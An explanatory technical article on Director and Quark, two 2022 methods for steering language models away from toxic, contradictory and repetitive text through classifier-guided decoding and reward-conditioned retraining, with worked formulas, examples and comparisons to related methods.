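# Controlled decoding and reward-based unlearning as safety guardrails for language models: Director and Quark compared

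## What problem do Director and Quark try to solve?

Director and Quark are guardrails, mechanisms that developers add to a language model (a program that continues text) to keep its output within set limits. Both try to make the model write less of what its developers do not want, such as insults, contradictions and repeated phrases. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, appeared in May 2022. *Director* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues), from Meta AI, McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila, followed in June. Director adds a classifier that adjusts every word choice while the model writes, whereas Quark retrains the model on its own graded output.

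The models in both papers are now outdated. Quark's experiments used versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Director's used GPT-2 and a chatbot with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, also called weights). Developers now train chat models extensively on human preferences before releasing them. These older models had no such training, so the underlying problem is easier to see in them.

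### From prompt to next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given a prompt, the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. A decoding rule then picks one token, and the program appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position.

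Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.50, "floor" 0.25, "sofa" 0.17, "roof" 0.05, and everything else 0.03. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it writes "mat" every time. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), samples from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, that set is "mat", "floor" and "sofa", so "roof" is never chosen. The set is smaller when a few tokens hold most of the probability and larger when it is spread over many.

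### Why a model trained on human text goes wrong

Developers train such a model by showing it text that people wrote and raising the probability of each token that actually came next. Formally, they minimise

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Maximum-likelihood training teaches a model to imitate its training text, and the web contains plenty of text that nobody wants imitated. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) checked GPT-2's training corpus of about 8 million documents with Google's Perspective API. Perspective is a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to belong to some class, in this case comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. An insult might get 0.9 and a remark about the weather 0.02. Of GPT-2's training documents, 4.3% scored 0.5 or higher, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist to keep out offensive Reddit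 forums.

To find out what the model does with that material, Gehman and colleagues split 100,000 web sentences in half and had several models continue each first half 25 times. Their main measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher for toxicity. Of the prompts that were not themselves toxic, 48% led GPT-2 to produce at least one such continuation. The measure is harsh, since a 2.6% risk per continuation, the same for every prompt, would be enough to produce that figure. But a product with many users generates many continuations, and some of the worst prompts looked innocent, ending in an opening quotation mark or a fragment like "full of".

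Repetition needs another explanation, because people hardly ever write that way. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) found that 43% of token sequences in a model's continuations were repeats under greedy decoding, compared with 0.5% in human writing. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again.

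The two groups disagree about what to fix. Holtzman and colleagues blame decoding methods that search for the most probable text, and they propose nucleus sampling instead. Welleck and colleagues blame the training objective. They argue that it puts little weight on which token ranks first and scores the model only on how it continues human text, not its own, so small errors accumulate. They report that their model's top prediction had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word a person actually wrote next. That comparison is a little unfair, since even a perfect model's top predictions would lean towards common words. Their better evidence is that changing the objective reduced repetition while decoding stayed greedy.

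Arora and colleagues add contradiction to the list of failures: a chatbot says it has no pets and two turns later mentions its dog.

Suppose moderators give the developer ten thousand offensive replies marked "never write this". The formula for $L$ has no term for this label, and training makes any text in the sum more likely. The developer can only leave the replies out, so the model learns nothing from them. Director starts from this problem. A good detector of bad text does not solve it either, as Lu and colleagues observe. The detector grades a finished passage and gives no token-by-token feedback, so ordinary training has no direct way to turn the grade into corrections to the weights.

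### How researchers score the results

A training method can use such grades as a reward. A reward function takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, where higher is better. In Quark's toxicity experiments, the reward is one minus Perspective's toxicity score, so an insult with a toxicity of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1.

A model that chases reward alone may end up writing strange text that happens to score well, and developers therefore also track how far it has moved from the original. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original's next-token probabilities $p_0$ and the retrained model's $p_\theta$:

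$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{v} p_0(v) \log \frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

If the original and retrained models both split their probability evenly between two tokens, the divergence is 0. If the retrained model shifts to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02, and at 0.9 and 0.1 it is about 0.51. A KL penalty adds this divergence to the training loss, so the loss rises as the retrained model drifts from the original.

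Both papers also measure whether the text remains good. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, usually a bigger one than the model under test, predicts a text. If the bigger model gives every token in a sentence a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Researchers usually treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but there are exceptions. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) reported a perplexity of 44.3 for GPT-2's completions of Shakespeare's couplets and 333.8 for Shakespeare's own lines.

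Dist-n measures variety as the number of distinct n-token sequences divided by the length of the text. "The dog saw the dog" has three distinct words out of five, so its Dist-1 is 0.6. For dialogue, Director's experiments use F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's reply and the reply a person gave. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that occur in the human reply and the share of the human's words that occur in the model's reply. If the person wrote "I love my two dogs" and the model writes "I love dogs", those shares are 1 and 0.6, and F1 is 0.75. Real scores are far lower, around 0.16 for the unmodified chatbot in Director's safety test, because a good reply can use quite different words.

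### Two places to intervene

The crudest guardrail is a list of banned words. When Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every swearword and slur on such a list to zero, GPT-2's toxicity probability fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. Many offensive sentences contain no offensive word. A better guardrail has to take context into account, which developers can achieve either during decoding or by changing the model's weights.

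Controlled decoding leaves the weights alone and changes the next-token probabilities while the model writes. Much of this work rests on Bayes' rule. If $a$ stands for a wanted property, such as "not toxic", then

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; P(a \mid x_{\le t})$$

A token's new probability is its old probability times the chance that text containing it has the property, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the model gives a rude token a probability of 0.6 and a polite one 0.4, and a classifier gives them a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of leading to clean text. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so after rescaling the polite token has a probability of 0.86.

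Four systems had steered decoding in this general spirit before Director:

- PPLM, by Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, uses a small classifier to nudge the model's internal activations towards the wanted property before each token. A KL term keeps the text fluent.
- GeDi, by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, runs a smaller language model twice at each step, once as if the text were desirable and once as if it were not. Comparing the two gives a score for every possible next token at once.
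- FUDGE, by Yang and Klein, trains a classifier on unfinished text to predict whether the finished text will have the property. It then reweights the 200 likeliest tokens.
- DExperts, by Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trains one small model on clean comments and another on toxic ones. At each step it adds the difference between their logits to the main model's.

How well these methods worked varied a good deal between studies. Gehman and colleagues found PPLM the best method they tried, with a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, though they drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it. Liu and colleagues used a larger GPT-2 and a retrained classifier and found that PPLM had almost no effect, with a toxicity probability of 0.518 compared with 0.520 for the plain model. DExperts reduced the same model's toxicity probability to 0.128.

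This family of methods is attractive because the main model needs no retraining. Liu and colleagues even steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, with access to only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. More recently, Rashid (2026) argues in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* for using small control models alongside an unchanged large one, because retraining is expensive and developers must repeat it whenever their requirements change.

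Changing the weights is nevertheless the default today, and this approach also predates Quark. The simplest version is further training on clean text. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 non-toxic documents and cut its toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.23, a strong result for such a simple method. Lu and colleagues object that a corpus with exactly the right qualities is hard to collect, and that a model may overfit to it and lose general skills.

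Unlikelihood training, from Welleck and colleagues, corrects the training objective. It adds $-\log(1 - P(c))$ to the usual loss for each unwanted token $c$. This term is large when the model gives $c$ a high probability and close to zero when the probability is low. For repetition, a program can find the unwanted tokens by checking the preceding text. Toxicity is harder because often no single token makes the text toxic.

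Reinforcement learning can handle that because it needs only a score for the whole output. The model generates text, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The standard algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It clips the training objective to remove the incentive to move the model too far in a single update. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied PPO to GPT-2 with a reward model trained on people's choices of the best of four continuations, and used a KL penalty to keep the text coherent. In practice, according to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), PPO also uses a learned value function to help judge whether an output did better than expected. Lu and colleagues object that such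 additional models often double the number of parameters to train.

### Where Director and Quark fit

Director combines controlled decoding with training. During decoding, it multiplies token probabilities by a classifier's score, much as FUDGE does, but its classifier is an extra output layer on the language model, and the two train together. The classifier learns from labelled examples of both good and bad replies, so it can use the moderators' ten thousand bad ones. Unlike the earlier decoding methods, Director in this form can only be used by developers who can train the language model.

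Quark changes the model's weights. It keeps the ordinary likelihood loss, which has no direct way to penalize bad text. To work around this, Quark sorts the model's own outputs by reward and puts a label for the reward level in front of each one. The model learns to associate bad text with the low-reward labels, and users get only text generated under the highest-reward label.

Lu and colleagues call this "unlearning" and compare it to editing a model "for rewards rather than datapoints". Quark makes behaviour that scores badly rarer. It does not remove the influence of particular training data, or a particular piece of knowledge, which is what "unlearning" often means in other research. The model can still write the bad text, since training has tied that text to the low-reward labels. Lu and colleagues suggest that developers erase those labels from the model before a public release, and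 they expect this to lower the rate of bad output without fully preventing it.

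## How does Director steer a model token by token?

Like FUDGE, Director builds on Bayes' rule, but it gets the language model's probability and the classifier's score from the same network.

### From Bayes' rule to a decoding rule

With $y$ for the wanted label, such as "safe", Bayes' rule in full reads:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, y) = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; P(y \mid x_{\le t})}{P(y \mid x_{<t})}$$

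Director doesn't need to estimate the denominator, because it is the same for every candidate token. For each candidate, Director multiplies the two factors in the numerator, one from the language model and one from the classifier, then divides by the sum of these products over all candidates.

Arora and colleagues add an exponent, gamma, to the classifier's factor:

$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z} \; P_{\text{LM}}(x_t) \; P_{\text{class}}(x_t)^{\gamma}$$

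Here $P_{\text{class}}(x_t)$ is the classifier's score for the candidate, and $Z$ is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a chatbot's reply begins "You are" and only three tokens can follow:

| Next token | Model's probability | Classifier's score | Result with gamma 1 | Result with gamma 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stupid" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| "right" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
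| "funny" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With gamma at 1, the products are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.16, and dividing each by their sum, 0.53, gives the fourth column. If the classifier is accurate, 0.53 is also the chance that the unsteered model would have gone on to produce a safe reply from this point. With gamma at 5, the three scores shrink to about 0.0003, 0.59 and 0.33 before the multiplication, so the insult comes up about once in 1,500 samples.

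The higher exponent also makes the harmless word "right" 2.7 times as likely as the equally harmless "funny", up from 1.7 times, although the choice between them has little to do with safety. A large gamma therefore changes the model's wording even where it was already safe.

Because of the division by $Z$, only the classifier's relative scores matter. If it gave all three tokens a score of 0.1, the common factor would cancel and the probabilities would return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Director has no score threshold below which it stops generating, so when every likely continuation is bad, it still picks one of them.

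Only a gamma of 1 follows from Bayes' rule. Yang and Klein note that developers could strengthen FUDGE in a similar way, but they chose not to because it "deviates from our Bayesian factorization". Krause and colleagues had already used an exponent above 1 in GeDi and called it a heuristic. Using a gamma of 5 is like treating one classifier's score as if five independent classifiers had all returned it, which overstates the evidence.

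There is a more charitable reading. *GenARM* (2024) starts from a standard result in reinforcement learning. If a model should earn as much reward as possible while paying a price $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from the original, the best solution is

$$\log P_{\text{new}} = \log P_{\text{original}} + \frac{1}{\beta} \, \text{reward} - \log Z$$

If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's score and the formula is applied one token at a time, the result is Director's rule with gamma equal to $1/\beta$. A gamma of 5 therefore corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.2, which is a low penalty for moving away from the original model. No single value of gamma is the correct one. Because the formula in *GenARM* applies to complete responses, a token-by-token rule can only approximate it.

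### One network with two heads

Director's shared core is a transformer, the standard neural network design for language models. It condenses the text so far into a vector $h$, a list of 1,024 numbers in the chatbot that Arora and colleagues used. Two output layers, or heads, take this vector as input.

The language-model head is the ordinary one, and because of its softmax one token can gain only if others lose. The classifier head also computes one number per token, but it puts each number through its own sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

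$$P_{\text{class}}(v) = \sigma(u_v \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $u_v$ is the row of weights for token $v$, and the formula omits a constant term for simplicity. Each token's sigmoid is computed separately, so any number of tokens can score 0.9 at once, and the scores need not add up to 1. The three in the table add up to 1.9.

This layout lets Director score the whole vocabulary in one pass. To compare the three candidates above, FUDGE must run its classifier separately on "You are stupid", "You are right" and "You are funny", because the candidate is part of the classifier's input. Director's input stops at "You are". Each candidate is represented only by a row of weights in the classifier head, and a single matrix multiplication compares all the rows with $h$. This takes about as much computation as the language-model head, which is a small part of a large transformer.

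Scoring every possible next token with FUDGE's method would take 50,257 classifier runs per position for GPT-2. Krause and colleagues note that a classifier that reads in both directions would need even more computation, because it would also have to reprocess all the earlier tokens each time. FUDGE avoids most of this work by scoring only the 200 most likely tokens, and Arora and colleagues scored only 10 in their FUDGE baseline. If all ten candidates are insults, the classifier can do little to help.

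Later researchers have tried both layouts. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) keeps the candidate in the input but stores the computations for earlier tokens, so scoring each candidate requires processing only one extra token. Like Director, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores every possible next token at once, but it uses a separate reward model instead of a head on the language model.

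One-pass scoring is less expressive than scoring each candidate as part of the input. A candidate in the input passes through every layer together with its context, whereas Director combines the two only in a final dot product. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) analyze this limit in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* by treating the scores as a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token. A one-pass head can only produce tables whose rank (roughly, the number of independent patterns in them) is no greater than the length of $h$. A rule that allows some pairs of first name and surname and blocks others can need a higher rank, because the right score for a surname depends heavily on the first name before it.

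For toxicity, the limit seems to matter little. Troshin and colleagues estimated that a low-rank table could fit the toxicity data with little error. They then trained a one-pass model to copy the scores of the per-candidate model from *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, and it closely matched that model's balance of toxicity and fluency. A version trained directly on the labelled data was slightly less fluent. Their limit applies to heads that output the reward itself, and Director's sigmoid loosens it somewhat.

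### Training the two heads together

Director needs two kinds of data. Ordinary text trains the language-model head with the usual loss, $L_{\text{LM}}$. Labelled text trains the classifier head with

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log P(y_t = c \mid x_{\le t})$$

where $c$ is the label that the example carries. For a reply that moderators marked "never write this", the loss for each token is $-\log(1 - P_{\text{class}}(x_t))$. This has the same form as the unlikelihood term, but it acts on the classifier's score instead of the language model's probability. The joint loss is

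$$L_{\text{train}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \gamma L_{\text{class}}$$

This gamma controls how much weight the classification task gets in training. The exponent in the decoding rule is also called gamma, but developers set the two separately.

At each step, the training program draws a small batch of either ordinary or labelled text, computes the matching loss rather than the whole sum, and adjusts the weights of the whole network, including the core. For the safety experiments, Arora and colleagues used Reddit conversations as the ordinary text and Wikipedia comments plus two sets of safety dialogues as the labelled text, and they counted both kinds equally.

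Since the labelled batches change the core, they also affect the language-model head indirectly. Setting the decoding gamma to 0 reduces the formula to standard language modelling, as Arora and colleagues write, but the underlying model differs slightly from the one they started with. In some experiments, the language-model head's perplexity rose slightly.

### What the labels leave out

The labels are the weakest part of Director's design. Most toxicity datasets have only one label per comment, and Director copies it to every token. If a toxic comment reads "Thanks for the edit, you stupid vandal", even "Thanks" is labeled as unwanted text.

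FUDGE copies labels in the same way because its classifier has to predict the label of the finished text from an unfinished one, as the second factor in Bayes' rule requires. If 1,000 comments in the data begin with "You are" and 300 of them turn out toxic, the best score for "are" in that position is 0.7. This kind of classifier can also favour words that make a target word more likely later. When Yang and Klein steered a model towards the topic of space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship" because the phrase led easily to the target word "Earth", although "ship" was not a target word itself. But the averaging only works for openings that occur often. A ten-word opening may occur only once in the dataset, and then the classifier has a single label to learn from, which may be toxic even if those ten words are harmless.

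Later systems reduce the problem. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* gives more weight to later positions in a text, where the label is more likely to fit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a system for detecting harmful exchanges, concentrates training on the tokens that matter most for the verdict, so that a harmless opening can still be scored as harmless. The problem hardly arises in Director's repetition experiments, because a program can label each token by whether it belongs to a repeated phrase.

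The chatbot has an encoder, which reads the user's message, and a decoder, which writes the reply, but most of the labelled comments in the safety data were single remarks with no message before them. Arora and colleagues therefore gave the encoder a copy of the comment itself. During training, the classifier had access to the whole comment before it scored the first word, which never happens when the chatbot is writing. Still, the copy worked better on their validation data than leaving the encoder empty or using only the longer conversations.

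Labels are also sparse. When a training comment continues "You are" with "stupid", only the sigmoid for "stupid" gets a label. In GPT-2, the other 50,256 sigmoids at that position would get none. A softmax would push the other tokens' scores down automatically, but independent sigmoids can drift to arbitrary values, and a large gamma then magnifies the noise. If two harmless tokens score 0.9 and 0.6, a gamma of 5 favours the first by a factor of more than seven.

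To counter this, Arora and colleagues propose label normalisation, an extra squared-error loss that pulls all the unlabelled sigmoids towards 0.5. It raised the share of replies to toxic prompts that an independent classifier judged safe from 0.903 to 0.933, cutting unsafe replies by almost a third. It also raised the share of replies without contradictions from 0.921 to 0.942. F1, the word overlap with human replies, rose by 0.002 in both tests, so quality did not suffer. Label normalisation brought no clear gain in the repetition test.

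A score of 0.5 is neutral only between tokens that lack labels. With gamma at 5, a token that the classifier rates as safe, with a score of 0.9, gets about 19 times the boost of one at 0.5. Words that rarely appear in the labelled data could lose out to common, safe ones for that reason alone. Troshin and colleagues use a similar penalty but pull unlabelled tokens towards the score of the text so far, so a token the classifier has learned nothing about leaves that score unchanged. Their penalty made the output more fluent, and toxicity fell by about as much as it did without the penalty.

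### Can a developer add the head to a finished model?

Arora and colleagues tried training only the new classifier head, with the core and the language-model head frozen. They conclude that this "does not work well", because the classifier is weaker when training cannot adapt the core to it. Many developers would prefer to leave a finished model unchanged in this way, and the language model would then be exactly the original whenever the decoding gamma is 0.

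The frozen version's results are mixed. On toxic prompts, it kept a little over half of the full method's gain, giving safe replies 77.5% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the full method and 60.7% for the unmodified chatbot. On contradictions, it kept nearly all of the gain, scoring 0.914 compared with 0.921 for the full method and 0.770 for the unmodified chatbot. On a repetition measure where lower is better, it reduced GPT-2's score from 74.8 to 34.3, while versions with an unfrozen core scored between 20.5 and 25.3. Adding a head to a finished model therefore gives weaker protection against toxicity than the full method, but it is still useful.

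Arora and colleagues suggest giving the classifier some layers of its own, and they mention early experiments in which this improved its accuracy but used more memory and ran somewhat slower. Later work supports the idea. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only a model's final layer to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards. The resulting detector beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. Simple linear classifiers on the model's internal activations did about as well as a separate classifier with 2% of the model's size. Detecting bad text is easier than ranking every possible next token, but *Large Language Models can be Strong* (2024) describes a method that steers decoding without retraining the model, using directions in its representations that separate toxic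 from non-toxic text.

A variant from Meta raises the question of how much of Director's effect comes from the decoding rule. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tests a "Director shared" whose classifier head has no rows of weights of its own. It multiplies the language model's logits by one learned number, adds another, and applies the sigmoid. This adds two parameters, where a full classifier head on GPT-2 Medium would add about 51 million. The variant's replies to toxic prompts were safe 94.4% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the full Director. On contradictions it scored 92.5%, compared with 94.7%, but its F1 was a point higher.

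In this variant, a token with a higher logit also gets a higher classifier score, as long as the learned multiplier is positive. Multiplying the two factors then cannot change which token ranks first at a given step, so most of the improvement must come from training, which directly lowers the logits of bad tokens. The frozen test also suggests that much of Director's benefit on toxicity comes from retraining the model, since a good part of it disappeared when the labelled data could no longer change the core.

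### Choosing gamma

Arora and colleagues tried a range of values for both gammas on the safety task. The safest models combined a low gamma in training with a high one in decoding. Quality, measured by F1, fell steadily as the decoding gamma rose, so they chose 5 as a compromise. Their appendix is inconsistent about the training gamma used with it, giving 0.2 in the list of settings for the best model but 0.1 in the discussion of the sweep. Anyone repeating the experiment should probably try both.

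The other two tasks needed a much lower gamma in decoding. For contradictions, the best model used a weight of 0.5 in training and a gamma of 1.0 in decoding, which is the value that Bayes' rule calls for. For repetition, the values were 0.1 and 0.8. The repetition model did best with a decoding gamma below 1 despite its low training weight, so a high gamma can't be needed only because a classifier trained with little weight produces scores that lie close together and have to be spread apart. Developers who use Director have to find the right gamma by experiment for each kind of text they want to avoid.

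## How does Quark train a model away from unwanted text?

Director multiplies token probabilities by a classifier's scores during decoding. Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, instead trains the model so that its own probabilities come close to the result of such a multiplication. The model conditions on a label, which is a reward token placed before the prompt. After training, the developer puts the token for the best text before every prompt, and no classifier has to run while the model writes.

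### The loop

Quark requires a trained language model, a set of prompts and a reward function. It trains a copy of the model and keeps the original frozen for comparison. It also adds K new tokens to the copy's vocabulary, from $r_1$ for the lowest reward to $r_K$ for the highest. The original model continues every prompt, the reward function scores the continuations, and the scored samples form the first data pool. Developers who already have suitable prompts and responses can start from those instead.

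Training then repeats four steps:

1. The current model continues each prompt with $r_K$ in front of it.
2. The reward function scores the new samples, which join the old ones in the pool.
3. The program sorts the whole pool by reward and cuts it into K quantiles of equal size. Each sample gets the reward token of its quantile.
4. The model trains on samples from all the quantiles, learning to continue each prompt as the sample does when the sample's reward token comes first. A KL penalty holds it near the original.

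For toxicity, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 85,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They used five quantiles, a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.05 and 8,000 training steps of 128 samples each. The model generated new samples every 500 steps, 16 times in all. If each round covered all the prompts, the pool grew to about 1.4 million samples, but training drew only about a million from it. The model therefore trained on each sample less than once on average, which gave it little opportunity to memorise any of them.

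The same loop works with any reward that can rank samples. To reduce repetition, Quark computes the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are not repeats and multiplies them to get the reward. If 20%, 10% and 5% of those sequences are repeats, the reward is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68. In the repetition experiment, the model generated half its samples with greedy decoding, because nucleus sampling alone would have produced too few repetitive examples to learn from. The experiment trained a smaller GPT-2 for 60,000 steps, with eight quantiles and a $\beta$ of 0.01.

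### Ten samples and five quantiles

Suppose the first pool contains ten samples. With five quantiles, each reward token gets two of them. The model then writes five more samples with $r_5$ in front of the prompt, and they score 0.85, 0.90, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.98. The pool now has 15 samples, so each token gets three:

| Reward token | Rewards in the first pool | Rewards after five new samples |
|---|---|---|
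| $r_5$ | 0.88, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 |
| $r_4$ | 0.72, 0.80 | 0.88, 0.90, 0.93 |
| $r_3$ | 0.55, 0.63 | 0.72, 0.80, 0.85 |
| $r_2$ | 0.30, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.55, 0.63 |
| $r_1$ | 0.05, 0.12 | 0.05, 0.12, 0.30 |

The sample with a reward of 0.88 has dropped from $r_5$ to $r_4$, although its text and score have not changed. A reward token stands for a rank in the current pool, so its meaning changes as the pool improves. The average reward under $r_5$ has risen from 0.915 to 0.967, so the model now has better examples to imitate when conditioned on that token.

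The bottom group has improved too, from an average of 0.085 to 0.157, because the sample at 0.30 has moved down into it. Lu and colleagues observed the same pattern in training, where the toxicity of the model's output fell over time under all five reward tokens and at every point was lowest under the best token and highest under the worst.

Because Quark ranks samples by reward, the scale of the reward doesn't matter. A developer could multiply every score by ten, or replace it with its logarithm, and each sample would stay in the same quantile. But ranking also discards information about how good or bad the text is. If 95% of the samples in a pool were harmless, the bottom fifth, labeled $r_1$, would still be mostly harmless, so $r_1$ would be a poor label for toxicity.

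Another weakness is that Quark ranks samples from all prompts together. Suppose one prompt breaks off in the middle of a quarrel, and its best continuation gets a reward of 0.6, while almost any continuation of a recipe gets 0.95. In training, the recipe will often appear with $r_5$ and the quarrel almost never will. But the developer puts $r_5$ in front of both when using the model, so the model has had the least training with $r_5$ on the prompts most likely to lead to unwanted text. Ranking the samples separately for each prompt would avoid this but would require several samples per prompt. Lu and colleagues do not include that variant in their ablations, which change or remove one part of the method at a time.

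### The objective and its penalty

In the training step, Quark maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a sampled continuation and $D_k$ is the set of samples in quantile $k$. For the two expectations, the program picks a quantile uniformly at random and then a sample from it. The first term inside the brackets is the ordinary likelihood objective with a reward token added to the prompt. The second penalises differences between the retrained model $p_\theta$ and the original $p_0$ at every position in the sample. The original never gets a reward token, so the penalty pulls the model towards its old behaviour under every reward token, including the best one.

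The reward affects training only through the sorting, which determines the token placed before each sample. It does not appear in the formula.

To see how the penalty works, suppose only two tokens can come next, a polite one with an original probability of 0.7 and a rude one with 0.3. If training moves these to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is

$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} = -0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154$$

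The divergence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Cutting the rude token's probability from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the divergence to 0.154 nats, and cutting it further to 0.01, which leaves the other token at 0.99, raises it to 0.778. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the corresponding penalties in the objective are only 0.008 and 0.039, so the likelihood term dominates unless a probability gets very close to zero.

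The penalty depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual penalty as starting from the new model and comparing it with the original, whereas Quark's formula starts from the original. In the usual order, the penalties for the two shifts above would be 0.116 and 0.309 nats, and the penalty for removing the rude token altogether would be only 0.357 nats. In Quark's order, the penalty grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero.

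This has a consequence for how thoroughly Quark can remove anything. For a single context and a single reward token, some algebra gives the probabilities that maximise the objective:

$$p_\theta = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\; p_{\text{samples}} + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\; p_0$$

Here $p_{\text{samples}}$ is how often each token comes next in that quantile's samples. The best solution is a weighted average of the samples and the original model, and with $\beta$ at 0.05 the original gets a weight of 1/21. Even if the rude token never occurs in any sample labelled $r_5$, the best solution still gives it a probability of 0.3/21, or about 1.4%. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which Lu and colleagues used in their toxicity tests, would exclude the rude token in this example, because the polite token alone exceeds the threshold. Sampling from the full distribution would produce the rude token about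 once in 70 tries.

A real network shares its weights across millions of contexts, so it will only roughly follow this average. It is also not certain which penalty the experiments used, because the short code listing published with the algorithm passes the two distributions to PyTorch, a programming library, in an order that computes the divergence from the new model to the original. If the actual training code did the same, the 1.4% floor does not apply to the reported models.

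### What Quark takes from earlier methods

The practice of putting a label before the text comes from *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with control codes. Most codes named the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, a horror forum or product reviews. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the "Horror" code and praised a kitchen tool under "Reviews". A document's code stays fixed because its source never changes. Quark also puts labels before text, but it labels text that the model wrote itself and reassigns the labels whenever the pool grows.

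Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) had already used reward as the label in *Decision Transformer*. They trained a GPT-style network on recordings of video games and simulated robots, inserting before each action the total reward that the player or robot went on to collect. The network thus learned which actions tend to precede high and low totals. To get good play, they entered a high total at the start. In a small demonstration, they trained the network only on random walks through a graph, and it found shortest paths when they steered it towards the highest possible total.

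The Decision Transformer learns from a fixed set of recordings, whereas Quark keeps generating new samples. Quark needs them partly because it cannot request anything better than the best existing quantile. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of Decision Transformers generally set the initial target above the highest return theoretically possible, to draw out better behaviour. Quark's labels are separate tokens instead of numbers on a scale, so with five quantiles there is no $r_6$. The reward a sample needs to be labelled $r_5$ rises only when better samples enter the pool.

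Quark simplifies the problem by treating a whole continuation as one action with one reward, whereas a Decision Transformer tracks the reward still to come after each action. As with Director's copied labels, if a continuation starts friendly and ends in an insult, the friendly part gets the same low label as the insult.

From PPO, and specifically from its use by Ziegler and colleagues, Quark takes the KL penalty. Besides keeping text coherent, they note, the penalty stops the model from drifting to kinds of text on which the reward function is no longer valid. But they put the penalty inside the reward:

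$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm depends only on the one continuation the model sampled, so it is a noisy estimate of the divergence. Quark computes the divergence exactly at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary. Quark also keeps $\beta$ fixed, while Ziegler and colleagues, in some of their experiments, adjusted it by up to 2% per update to hold the divergence at a target.

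Using a fixed penalty weight no longer distinguishes Quark from PPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also uses one and reports that most recent PPO implementations do too. The weight in its main experiments is 0.05, the same as Quark's, but the two values are not comparable. In PPO the penalty is weighed against the reward, so the right $\beta$ depends on the reward's scale, while in Quark it is weighed against the log-likelihood of the samples.

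Quark also omits PPO's learned value function and clipping. It sorts outputs by reward instead of comparing each output's reward with the value function's estimate of the expected reward. This is cruder, because a value function can learn that text about quarrels usually gets lower rewards than text about recipes, but sorting doesn't require a second model.

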